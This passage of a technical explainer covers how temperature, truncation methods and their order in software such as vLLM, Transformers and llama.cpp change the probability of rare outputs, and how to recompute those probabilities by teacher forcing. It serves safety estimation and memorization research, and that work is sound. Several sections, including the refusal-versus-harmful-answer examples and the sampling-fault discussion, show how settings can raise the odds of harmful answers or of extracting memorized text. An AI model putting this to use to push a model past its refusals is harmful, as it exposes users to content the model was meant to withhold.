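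There is also an exact test for any temperature. It replaces the ordinary entropy with the Rényi entropy, a family of measures of spread with an adjustable order α:

H_α = log(Σ_v p(v)^α) / (1 − α)

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that −log S_t equals (α − 1) times the Rényi entropy of order α = 1/T. Putting this into the formula for the change gives

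log [q_T(y | x) / p(y | x)] = (1/T − 1) × [sum of Rényi entropies of order 1/T − surprisal of y]

Cooling to T makes the sequence more probable if its surprisal is below this sum, and heating to T makes it more probable if its surprisal is above the sum. In the toy model, the Rényi entropy per step is 0.83 for T = 0.5 and 1.27 for T = 2. The average surprisal per token is 1.88 for V, 2.30 for U and 0.51 for W, so these large temperature changes shift the probability of each output in the same direction as small ones do.

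Heating can lower a likely token's probability much more with a real vocabulary than in the toy model. In an extreme case, the top token has a probability of 0.9 and GPT-2's other 50,256 tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. At T = 2 the normalizer is about 72, and the top token's probability falls to 0.013. The Rényi entropy is 8.5 per step, so if every step were like this, a text would become more likely only if its tokens had a typical probability below about 1 in 5,000. Real tails are less even, but heating still shifts probability in the same direction. Strong heating mainly makes gibberish more likely. It can make a coherent harmful answer rarer, because most of the answer's tokens are predictable once it has begun.

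### Tempering tokens and tempering whole texts

It is easy to confuse ordinary temperature with a different operation, which raises the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T and normalizes once over all texts:

π_T(y | x) = p(y | x)^(1/T) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x)^(1/T)

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this the power distribution and prove that ordinary low-temperature sampling doesn't produce it. The power distribution uses the same normalizer for every text, so it preserves the model's ranking of texts. Token-by-token temperature divides each text's weight by the product of the normalizers along its path, which has an effect similar to the local normalization distortion that truncation causes. The two methods agree only if this product is the same for every text (*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, 2026). The toy model meets this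 condition for texts of equal length, so we need a model whose second step depends on its first to show the difference.

Suppose a model writes A with a probability of 0.4 and B with a probability of 0.6. After A it always writes C. After B it writes C or D with equal probability. At T = 0.5 the two operations give different rankings:

| Output | Base sampler | Token-by-token temperature | Power distribution |
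|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| BC | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| BD | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The token sampler first chooses between A and B. It squares their probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, which favors B, without accounting for the later split between C and D. The power distribution squares the probabilities of the whole sequences, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which favors AC. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the token-by-token method "myopic" for this reason.

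Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the size of the gap for any two candidate tokens a and b. Going from token-by-token temperature to the power distribution multiplies the odds of a against b by

exp[(1 − α)(H_α(a) − H_α(b))]

where α = 1/T and H_α(a) is the Rényi entropy of everything that could follow a. In the example, this entropy is zero after A and log 2 after B, so the factor is 2. The odds of A against B are 0.44 under token-by-token temperature and 0.89 under the power distribution. The gap disappears at the last token of a text, as Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, note, because nothing follows it.

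Changing the temperature from step to step doesn't always remove the difference between temperature sampling and the power distribution. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) proves this with a case in which two first tokens are equally probable. Every temperature leaves them equally probable, but the power distribution gives more probability to the one with the more predictable continuation.

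Lowering the temperature token by token can even make a model's outputs more varied. In a two-step model from Mattei and Loureiro, the first token is either A, with probability 0.51, or B, with probability 0.49. A is followed by an almost even choice of second token, and B by an almost certain one. Lowering T from 0.5 to 0.1 shifts probability toward A, and the entropy of the two-token output rises from 1.053 to 1.077. The effect is small and the model is artificial, but lowering the temperature can never raise the entropy of the power distribution.

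### What sampling from the power distribution achieves

Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly for a real model, because its normalizer is a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly rewriting a draft from a random point onward and using the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. Their power of four is equivalent to T = 0.25. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 percent at temperature one, 69.0 percent with ordinary temperature at 0.25 and 74.8 percent with their method. Their method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

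These results show that the rewriting procedure improves accuracy, but not that it reaches the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues found that this sampler and two faster ones mostly search for probable texts. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the faster samplers scored 70.6 percent. A simpler procedure, which generated 16 texts in parallel and repeatedly copied the most probable ones, scored 70.0 percent.

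Talwar and colleagues also trained models to imitate the power distribution directly, and with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B the outputs collapsed into very short answers. The power distribution favors short texts because longer texts usually have lower probabilities, and squaring the probabilities turns a hundredfold difference into a ten-thousandfold one. But Karan and Du's outputs were slightly longer than the base model's, averaging 679 tokens against 600. Talwar and colleagues would attribute this to Karan and Du's sampler failing to converge.

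Gareev and colleagues similarly found that, with top-k and top-p, global normalization produced shorter texts on average than local normalization. They also proved that, for some models, the divergence between the two resulting distributions grows at least in proportion to the maximum text length. They did not test temperature, but the mechanism is the same, because normalizing at each step offsets the extra factors in a longer text's probability.

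Raising sequence probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them doesn't predict how likely a deployed system is to produce a rare output. Suppose two fifty-token texts have the same base probability, but at T = 0.5 the normalizer is 0.43 at each step of the first and 0.30 at each step of the second, where the next token is less predictable. The power distribution leaves the two texts equally probable, but the ordinary sampler makes the second about 66 million times as probable as the first.

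### Which wordings carry the event

The probability of an event at temperature T is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings at that temperature. Near temperature one, each wording's effect on this sum is weighted by its base probability, so the wordings that make up most of the event's probability largely determine whether it rises or falls. Slight cooling makes the event more probable exactly when the average surprisal of its wordings is below the average of their summed next-token entropies, with both averages weighted by base probability.

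If V and U are the only wordings of a harmful answer, V accounts for 78 percent of the answer's probability. The answer's probability falls 27-fold at T = 0.5, close to the 23-fold fall for V alone, and rises 2.9-fold at T = 2.

Temperature can also change which wording contributes most of an event's probability. Suppose that a fifty-token output is harmful if it either begins with V or is W. Under the base sampler (T = 1), the probability of a harmful output is 0.0036, almost all of it from V. At T = 0.5, it falls to 0.00024, with about a third from W. At T = 0.25, it rises to 0.22, nearly all from W. An event's probability can therefore fall and then rise as the temperature drops, although a single sequence's probability can't. Someone who measured only at T = 1 and T = 0.5 might conclude that lowering the temperature makes harmful outputs rarer, and would greatly underestimate their probability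 at T = 0.25.

A temperature change can also raise the probability of one wording while lowering the total probability of the behavior it belongs to. Suppose an answer is harmful whenever it opens with the toy model's fifth-ranked token. At T = 0.5, the probability of a harmful answer falls 43-fold, from 0.01 to 0.00023. Later tokens don't affect this figure, because temperature only moves probability among continuations that all count as harmful. But the wording that follows the harmful opening with 49 first-ranked tokens becomes about 176,000 times as probable, so anyone who tracked only that wording would wrongly conclude that cooling had made the behavior far more common.

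The effect of temperature also depends on where the wordings diverge. For example, suppose that at T = 1 a model gives one fixed refusal 99 percent of the time and a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, in one of 100 equally likely wordings. If all the harmful wordings share an opening token that the refusal lacks, that token has a probability of 0.01, and at T = 0.5 the harmful answer appears about once in 9,800 outputs. If each harmful wording has its own opening token instead, each of those tokens has a probability of 0.0001, and at T = 0.5 the harmful answer appears about once in 980,000 outputs.

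Under the power distribution, the rate is one in 980,000 no matter where the wordings diverge, because each complete wording competes separately with the refusal. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found a related effect in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* when they drew several solutions to a problem and took the most common answer. A correct answer reached by many moderately probable solutions can lose to a wrong answer reached by one very probable solution. With a power of four, accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

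## What changes when temperature and truncation are used together?

Combining temperature with truncation can make an output impossible that either setting alone would allow. In the toy model, U (the third-ranked token three times) has a probability of 0.00117 under top-p 0.9 alone and 0.000012 at T = 0.5 alone. Applying T = 0.5 and then top-p 0.9 reduces its probability to zero.

Once the kept set K is known, the combined sampler's probabilities are simple to write down:

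q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_(j in K) p_j^(1/T) if token i is in K, and q_i = 0 otherwise

Rescaling the kept tokens' probabilities before applying temperature makes no difference, because it multiplies them all by the same factor, which the final division cancels. The order of truncation and temperature therefore matters only when it changes which tokens are in K.

For a whole sequence, the formula is the tempered one with a smaller sum in the denominator. A surviving sequence has the probability

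q(y | x) = p(y | x)^(1/T) / (R_1 × R_2 × … × R_L)

where R_t adds up p^(1/T) over the kept set at step t instead of over the whole vocabulary.

### How temperature moves each cutoff

If the sampler applies temperature first, top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking.

Unlike top-k, top-p can keep a different set of tokens when the temperature changes. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of each token relative to every less probable one, so the combined probability of the top two tokens, or the top ten, also rises. The sampler then reaches p with the same number of tokens or fewer. Raising the temperature has the opposite effect. At a very high temperature, all tokens are almost equally probable, and top-p at 0.9 would keep about 45,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

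A newer method called min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction b of the top token's. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a b between 0.05 and 0.1. Temperature raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power 1/T, so a token survives if

(p_i / p_max)^(1/T) ≥ b, which is the same as p_i / p_max ≥ b^T

where p_max is the top token's probability. With b = 0.1, a token needs 32 percent of the top token's original probability at T = 0.5, 10 percent at T = 1 and only 1 percent at T = 2.

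The table shows how many of the toy model's five tokens survive when temperature comes first.

| Temperature | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Under top-p and min-p, raising the temperature can add tokens to the kept set but never removes any, so each text has a lowest temperature at which it can occur. With top-p at 0.9, that temperature is about 0.80 for U and 3.6 for V, which consists of the fifth-ranked token followed by the first-ranked token twice. W contains only first-ranked tokens, so it can occur at any temperature. A text that fails the kept-set test at T = 0.7 also fails at every lower temperature, so there is no need to repeat the test there.

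Near these temperatures, a tiny change of setting can have a large effect. Lowering T from 0.81 to 0.80 reduces the probability of U from 0.00043, or about 1 in 2,300, to zero. It also makes W 60 times as probable, because truncation now removes the third-ranked token at all fifty steps and redistributes its probability to the other two. Without truncation, the same change would make W only 37 percent more probable.

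Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a real model completes a sentence describing a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent and "sunlight" 1.3 percent, so top-p at 0.9 would keep only "light". At temperature 3, the probability of "light" falls to 34.4 percent and the six most probable tokens total only 54 percent, so top-p has to keep many more tokens to reach 90 percent. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight" at that temperature.

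Nguyen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the open model Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. When they raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5, accuracy fell from 27.7 to 0.7 percent under top-p and from 30.9 to 18.4 percent under min-p. Under top-k it fell from 17.6 percent to zero, even though top-k keeps the same number of tokens at both temperatures. Limiting which tokens can be sampled is therefore not enough to preserve accuracy, because a higher temperature also evens out the probabilities of the tokens that remain.

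### Temperature first or truncation first

If temperature comes first, at T = 0.5, the toy model's first two tokens have probabilities of 0.829 and 0.144. These sum to 0.973, so top-p at 0.9 removes the third token and U becomes impossible. If top-p comes first, the first two tokens sum to 0.85, so top-p keeps the third. Temperature then lowers the third token's probability to 0.01 / (0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.01) = 0.0231, and U has a probability of 0.0231³, or about 0.000012.

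The next table compares the two orders for top-p 0.9.

| Temperature | U, temperature first | U, top-p first | V, temperature first | V, top-p first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.000012 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0079 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0072 | 0.018 | 0.0099 | 0 |

Applying temperature before top-p rules out more texts when the temperature is below one and fewer when it is above one. At T = 4, V becomes possible again. When both orders leave a text possible, it is at least as probable under the order that keeps fewer tokens, because the probability is shared among fewer alternatives. At T = 0.5, W has a probability of 0.00033 with temperature first and 0.00010 with top-p first.

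With a real vocabulary, the order can matter far more when the temperature is high. In the extreme case from the discussion of heating, GPT-2's top token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 50,256 tokens share the rest equally. Truncating first with top-p at 0.9 leaves only the top token, so the sampler always draws it at any temperature. If the sampler applies T = 2 first, top-p keeps about 45,000 tokens, and the sampler draws the top token about 1.5 percent of the time.

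### Which order common software uses

Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running open models, applies temperature before truncation. It truncated first until November 2020, when a code change, *moved temperature wrapper before topP/topK (#8686)*, reversed the order. An older experiment that reports T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9 may therefore have used a different sampler from a newer one with the same settings.

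vLLM also applies temperature before top-k and top-p. As Nguyen and colleagues describe, both vLLM and Transformers compute the min-p cutoff after temperature, so in both of them the cutoff on the original ratio is b^T.

llama.cpp does the opposite. According to Debian's *llama-server* manual page, which documents the program's built-in server, the default sequence runs through top-k, top-p and min-p and ends with temperature. Users can change the sequence with a single option. The defaults are a temperature of 0.80, a k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05.

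Moving a model from one program to another can therefore change the probability of a rare output even when every number in the configuration stays the same. If the toy model runs with T = 0.8, top-p 0.9 and no other truncation, U appears about once in 2,500 attempts in llama.cpp's order and never in the order that Transformers and vLLM use. With min-p at 0.05 and T = 3, a token must have at least one-twentieth of the top token's original probability to be kept in llama.cpp, but only one eight-thousandth in the other two programs.

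A report of a rare-output estimate should name the settings, the software, and the order in which the software applies temperature and truncation. The order doesn't matter if top-k is the only truncation method or if the temperature is one.

### Cutoffs designed around temperature

Some researchers want temperature to control how evenly a sampler chooses among plausible tokens without changing which tokens count as plausible. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, look for a steep drop in the sorted logits and cut there. If z_1 is the highest logit and z_V the lowest, they compute for each rank i

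w_i = (z_i − z_(i+1)) / (z_1 − z_V) × 1/i

and keep all tokens down to the rank where w_i is largest. The factor 1/i favors drops near the top of the list. In the toy model, the weights are 0.21, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.08, so min-k keeps only the first token. W becomes certain, while V and U become impossible.

Dividing every logit by T scales the drops and the full range by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. Ding and colleagues use this to prove that the kept set doesn't depend on temperature. The proof doesn't cover a fallback in their method, which sets a minimum number of tokens to keep by dividing a constant (3 by default) by the range of the logits. That minimum would grow if the sampler measured the range after applying a temperature above 1. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the kept set before it applies temperature.

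Temperature doesn't affect the cutoff of any truncation method if the sampler truncates first, as llama.cpp does by default with top-p. Min-k's main cutoff also stays the same in software that applies temperature first. An earlier method, top-nσ, achieves this too by keeping tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest. With n = 1, it keeps two tokens in the toy model. Ding and colleagues object that the standard deviation depends mostly on the thousands of irrelevant tokens in the tail.

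In tests on four reasoning benchmarks, accuracy under top-k, top-p and min-p fell almost to zero at T = 10, while min-k and top-nσ still produced usable reasoning. Keeping the same tokens at every temperature can't fully explain the difference, because the top-k baseline always kept the 20 most likely tokens and its accuracy still fell almost to zero. Min-k probably does better largely because it keeps very few tokens when the model is confident, and temperature has no effect when only one token is kept.

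Another method, p-less, lets the cutoff move with temperature but removes the setting that a developer would otherwise have to choose. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, keep every token whose probability after temperature is at least

q_1² + q_2² + … + q_V²

This sum is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token, and its negative logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order 2. Raising the temperature makes the distribution more even, which lowers the sum and therefore the cutoff.

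In the toy model at T = 1, the p-less cutoff is 0.4342. Only the first-ranked token passes, so p-less, like min-k, makes W certain and V and U impossible. At T = 4, the cutoff falls to 0.22 and the second-ranked token also passes. Tan and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.5 to 2 and report that raising the temperature reduced quality much less with p-less than with other methods. This protection is limited because, as the temperature rises further, the kept set approaches the set of all tokens with above-average logits, which contains three tokens in the toy model but could contain tens of thousands in a real vocabulary.

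Under min-k, a rare output needs only one kept-set test, because a text that is impossible at one temperature is impossible at all of them. P-less requires a separate test for each temperature, since changing the temperature can make an impossible text possible.

### Settings in deployed systems

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025), which explains a series of faults in its Claude models, states that Claude uses top-p sampling in production, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. It doesn't specify whether Claude applies temperature before or after this truncation.

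Such high thresholds barely affect the probability of a surviving text at temperature one. Truncation at 0.999 can raise the probability of a 500-token text by at most 65 percent, compared with a factor of up to about 10^23 at 0.9. But high thresholds can still remove a token that a rare output contains. In the toy model, top-p at 0.99 keeps four tokens and makes V impossible, while 0.999 keeps all five and leaves V's probability at 0.0036. An estimate for "Claude's usual top-p" would therefore be incomplete without the exact value.

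llama.cpp's defaults cut much deeper. In the earlier example of a model that starts with the same refusing word 96 percent of the time, suppose that the most likely other opening has a probability of 3.5 percent. The default top-p removes that opening. Min-p would remove it too, because it has less than one-twentieth of the refusing word's probability. A sampler with top-p at 0.99 and a temperature of one keeps it, and the model could then go on to give a harmful answer in about one output in 28.

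Whoever runs an open model can also change all these settings or switch truncation off.

### Small numerical differences at a cutoff

Computers store logits and probabilities with limited precision. Under the base sampler, a small error in a logit causes a similarly small relative error in a token's probability. With truncation, the same error can change a token's probability from zero to a positive value, or the reverse.

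The toy model shows this at a top-p of 0.99. Its first four probabilities sum to exactly 0.99, so the sampler removes the fifth-ranked token and V is impossible. If the logits are rounded to two decimals (4.09, 3.22, 2.30, 1.39 and 0), the sum falls to 0.98998, so the sampler has to keep the fifth token to reach 0.99, and V has a probability of 0.0036. The rounding changes each logit by less than 0.005 and would change V's probability under the base sampler by only about 0.1 percent.

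Real systems often round more coarsely than that. Anthropic reported that its models computed next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Near 4, neighboring numbers in this format are about 0.03 apart. According to vLLM's documentation, its sampler converts the logits to 32-bit numbers in one of its first steps. This makes the later arithmetic more accurate but can't restore digits already lost to rounding.

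A temperature below 1 magnifies these errors, since dividing the logits by T also divides their errors by T. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.04 at T = 0.25. Under top-k with k = 40, a small error can swap the 40th and 41st tokens if their logits are nearly equal. A text that needs one of those tokens then changes from possible to impossible, or the reverse.

The errors also vary from one run to the next, because the logits for the same prompt can change slightly with the number of requests the hardware processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that outputs are not deterministic in practice even at temperature zero, whether one uses a commercial interface or runs software such as vLLM on one's own hardware. Under greedy decoding, a tiny difference between the two highest logits decides which token has probability one and which has zero.

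For a text close to a cutoff, the rate users encounter is an average over these variations. If the fifth-ranked token is kept in one of every hundred runs, V's overall probability is about 0.000036, or 1 in 28,000. A single offline calculation would wrongly give either zero or 0.0036. Anyone who runs the kept-set test should therefore record how close each token comes to the cutoff and treat narrow failures as uncertain.

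### The fault in Claude's top-k

In August 2025, a fault in how Anthropic's software selected tokens began to affect some of Claude's answers. The company ran Claude partly on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and split each model across many of them. To apply top-p, the software had to sort token probabilities stored on different chips, which was slow. Anthropic sped this up with an approximate top-k operation, which finds the most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable ones.

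The trouble went back to a bug Anthropic found in December 2024, which occasionally made its software drop the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some operations used bf16 and others a more precise 32-bit format, so they could rank different tokens first. For example, probabilities of 0.3996 and 0.4004 round to the same number in bf16 but remain different in the 32-bit format. Engineers added a workaround.

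In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The approximate top-k returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and could drop the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

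Losing the top token can make rare outputs much more probable, because its probability is redistributed among the remaining tokens. If a refusing first word with a probability of 0.96 is dropped, the remaining first words become about 25 times as probable. Anthropic's postmortem describes a loss of quality but gives no figures for refusals or harmful answers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened.

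A different fault in the same period gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28 and to Sonnet 4 until September 2. An estimate from a copy of the model without the fault would have missed these outputs at any temperature and top-p.

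Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the loss of quality that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. That should help detect faults that affect many answers, but a test of a few thousand prompts would still be very unlikely to reveal a fault that raises a harmful output's probability from one in a billion to one in a million.

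Anthropic also replaced the approximate top-k with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit precision. It noted that the correction could slightly change which tokens near the top-p threshold are kept, and that some users might want to adjust their top-p setting. The original approximation relied on the assumption that errors among the least probable tokens don't affect quality. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary answers, but a rare output may depend on those tokens, so even an approximation that works as intended can change the output's probability.

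## How can one output's probability be recomputed for a different sampler?

If someone already has the text, computing its probability under another sampler takes one pass through the model and some arithmetic. The model doesn't have to generate the text by chance, so the method works even for W, which has a base probability of 8 in a trillion. It requires the model's next-token probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

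### The procedure

The method relies on teacher forcing, which means feeding the prompt and the text through the model together instead of letting the model choose the tokens. Since the whole text is known in advance, the model can compute the next-token distributions for all positions in a single pass. The remaining work is the same for each token of the text:

1. Take the model's logits at that position.
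2. Apply the target sampler's steps in the order its software uses.
3. If the text's token is outside the kept set, stop, because the text has a probability of zero.
4. Otherwise, rescale the kept probabilities to sum to one and add the log of the token's new probability to a running total.

After the last token, the exponential of the total is the sequence probability. In pseudocode, for a prompt x and a text with tokens y_1 to y_L:

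```
total = 0
for t = 1 to L:
    z = logits after x, y_1, ..., y_(t-1)
    z, K = target_sampler(z)    # adjusted logits, kept set
    if y_t not in K: return 0
    total += z[y_t] - log(sum of exp(z[v]) for v in K)
return exp(total)
```

Adding logs avoids a rounding problem. The product of several hundred small probabilities can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero, which would make a possible text look like one that truncation had ruled out. For very long texts, it is safer to report the sum of the logs than to convert it back to a probability.

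The result is the probability that an output begins with the text. Including the end-of-text token as the last token gives the probability that the output is exactly this text.

The second step has to cover everything the software does to the logits, not just temperature and truncation. vLLM can ban certain tokens, add a fixed bias to others and apply penalties for repetition before it applies temperature. llama.cpp also applies penalties first by default, as Ewerlof notes in *Sampling args in llama-server*. A repetition penalty depends on the preceding tokens, which teacher forcing supplies. It could make W, which repeats one token fifty times, far less probable.

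In the toy model at T = 0.7 without truncation, dividing the third-ranked token's base log-probability of −2.303 by 0.7 gives −3.289. The normalizer is 0.669, and subtracting its log, −0.402, gives −2.887. U contains this token three times, so its total log-probability is −8.661 and its probability is 0.00017. The table also includes two other samplers.

| Target sampler | Tokens kept | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|
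| T = 1, top-k with k = 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.00103 |
| T = 0.7, no truncation | 5 | 0.00108 | 0.00017 |
| T = 1.5, then top-p 0.98 | 5 | 0.0071 | 0.0030 |

With k = 4, V has a probability of zero because its first token ranks fifth. Under the last sampler, temperature lowers the combined probability of the top four tokens from 0.99 to 0.969, so top-p keeps the fifth token to reach 0.98. If the software truncated before applying temperature, it would remove that token. V would then have a probability of zero, and U's would rise to 0.0033.

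### What to store

Anyone who saves the full set of logits at each position can later recompute the output's probability for any sampler without running the model again. The full set of log-probabilities works too, because log-probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant at each position. With GPT-2's vocabulary and 32-bit numbers, either set takes about 200 kilobytes per token, or about 100 gigabytes for 10,000 passages of fifty tokens.

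For top-k and top-p at temperature one, four numbers per token are enough:

- the token's log-probability
- its rank
- the total probability of the tokens ranked above it
- the retained mass

A token's rank and the total probability of the tokens ranked above it show whether top-k or top-p keeps the token and how close it is to the cutoff. The retained mass, which is the total probability of the kept tokens, depends on k or p, so comparing several settings requires storing one value for each. With a single setting, the stored values for the 10,000 passages take about 8 megabytes.

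These four numbers aren't enough to recompute the probability at a new temperature, because that also requires the new normalizer, which depends on how the model spreads probability over all the other tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.10 in two contexts. In the first, one other token has the remaining 0.90. In the second, nine other tokens have 0.10 each. At T = 0.5, the token's probability falls to 0.012 in the first context but stays at 0.10 in the second. Over ten such tokens, the two sequence probabilities would differ by a factor of more than a billion, although their base probabilities are identical.

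Without truncation, each temperature therefore requires only one extra number per token, the sum of p^(1/T) over the vocabulary. If the target sampler also truncates after applying temperature, the sum must include only the tokens it keeps, and the top-p test needs the total probability, after temperature, of the tokens ranked above the one sampled. It is easier to save these values for a list of likely settings during the pass than to recover a missing one later.

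A sequence's probabilities at two temperatures also give a lower bound on its probability at any temperature between them. Without truncation, the log of the probability is a concave function of 1/T, so between two known points it can't fall below the straight line that joins them. U has a probability of 0.001 at T = 1 and 0.000012 at T = 0.5. The line gives a lower bound of 0.00015 at T = 0.7, close to the true 0.00017. The bound can fail with top-p because the set of kept tokens may change between the two temperatures.

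The saved values for each token also let us move the boundary between prompt and output. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, by Jamie Hayes and colleagues, points out that one pass over a passage is enough to find the probability of any later stretch given all the text before it, by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in that stretch.

### Memorized text as a real case

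Memorization research suits this procedure because the target text is known exactly. The usual yes-or-no test gives a model the start of a training passage, generates a continuation by greedy decoding, and checks whether it matches the original. Hayes and colleagues instead define a passage as extractable for a given n and P if n independent attempts have a probability of at least P of producing the exact continuation at least once. The greedy test is the special case in which n and P are both one.

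The definition always refers to a particular sampler. Teacher forcing gives the continuation's probability under that sampler, and the formula for repeated attempts converts that probability into n for any P. This takes no more computation than the greedy test.

In one of their examples, Pythia 12B received the first 50 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 50. The correct token was the model's top choice for the first 36 tokens and its second choice for the 37th. After the correct 37th token, every remaining token was the model's top choice. Greedy decoding chose a different 37th token, and the rest of its output diverged from the passage, so someone testing only with greedy decoding would conclude that the model can't reproduce it. Under top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of one, the model produces the whole continuation with a probability of 16.2 percent. A user would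 need about six attempts on average to get it, and 17 for a 95 percent chance.

No token in the continuation ranks below second, so the continuation survives top-k for any k of at least 2. A smaller k retains less probability at each step, so at k = 2 the continuation's probability is at least 16.2 percent. At k = 1, which is greedy decoding, its probability is zero. Under the base sampler it can't be above 16.2 percent, because truncation never makes a surviving text less probable. The ranks and the 16.2 percent aren't enough to calculate its probability at T = 0.7, which also requires the normalizers.

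In other cases, the greedy test failed because of a single wrong detail. In a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player, greedy decoding placed the player at the 1984 Summer Olympics instead of the 1988 Games. Top-k sampling with k = 40 reproduces the original text with a probability of 9.09 percent.

Similarly, Llama 1 13B reproduces a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with a probability of 0.1431 under the same sampler. Cooper and colleagues found that greedy decoding instead produces a near-copy, which has a probability of 0.1477. A yes-or-no test of exact copying would pass the first text and fail the second, even though they are almost equally likely.

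Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001. Earlier work had checked this threshold for top-k with k = 40, and it doesn't necessarily apply to other samplers. In the toy model, U would pass with k = 4 and fail at T = 0.7.

To check the one-pass calculation, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B. The observed chance of getting the passage at least once matched the chance they had computed. A thousand draws can't confirm a probability of one in a billion, so the check covers only passages that appear fairly often. But the arithmetic is the same for rarer ones, and the errors most likely to spoil it, such as applying temperature and truncation in the wrong order, would often show up in common texts too. A similar check is therefore worth running whenever the software or the sampler changes.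 The test texts should include some with tokens close to the cutoff, because texts made up of top-ranked tokens always survive truncation.

### Log-probabilities before or after the sampler

Software may report log-probabilities from the model's own distribution or from the one the sampler draws from. By default, vLLM reports "raw" values, which it computes before applying temperature, penalties and truncation. A setting switches it to "processed" values, computed after all three. According to a comment in vLLM's code, the previous sampler reported values from after penalties and temperature, so log-probabilities saved from an old experiment may not be comparable with new ones.

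Confusing the two can cause large errors. Suppose someone runs the toy model at T = 0.5 but estimates U's probability by summing its raw log-probabilities. The result is 0.001, which is 82 times too high. If the sampler also applies top-p at 0.9 after temperature, the result is still 0.001, although U can't occur. The opposite mistake is to apply T = 0.5 to values that already include it, which sharpens the distribution twice and gives the result for T = 0.25.

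A user can tell whether an interface returns raw or processed log-probabilities by requesting them for the first output token, with the same prompt, at two temperatures above zero. Raw values stay the same, apart from small numerical differences, while processed values change.

Raw values are better to store because they can be converted to probabilities under any sampler. Processed values give the probability under the current sampler directly, but they lose the original values of the tokens that truncation removed. For example, values processed with top-p at 0.9 can't be used to recover the result for 0.99.

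### Interfaces that return only a few tokens

Open models place few limits on rescoring. vLLM can return log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position of a supplied prompt, so one can score a text by placing it at the end of the prompt. It can also force the model to output a given sequence of tokens while computing their real log-probabilities. An answer on the vLLM forum, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, explains that vLLM returns at most 20 log-probabilities per position by default. Users can raise the limit to the full vocabulary, but returning more values for generated text slows vLLM down considerably. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, a page in the documentation for its own software for running models, describes an option that returns the logits for every prompt token.

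Commercial interfaces are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes an interface that returns log-probabilities only for output tokens, with at most the 20 most likely alternatives at each position. Users therefore cannot directly score a text they supply. The model would first have to produce that text as output, which is unlikely if the text is rare.

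Even for an output that does appear, 20 alternatives may not be enough to recompute its probability. They suffice for top-k at temperature one if k is 20 or less, and for top-p if the listed probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 40, they don't show the total probability of the tokens top-k keeps, or whether an unlisted token ranks 21st or 41st. A token outside the list may not have a reported probability. *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a reference page for an older version of OpenAI's Java library, describes the value as a token's log-probability if it is among the 20 most likely. A less likely token is then known only to be no more probable than the 20th on the list.

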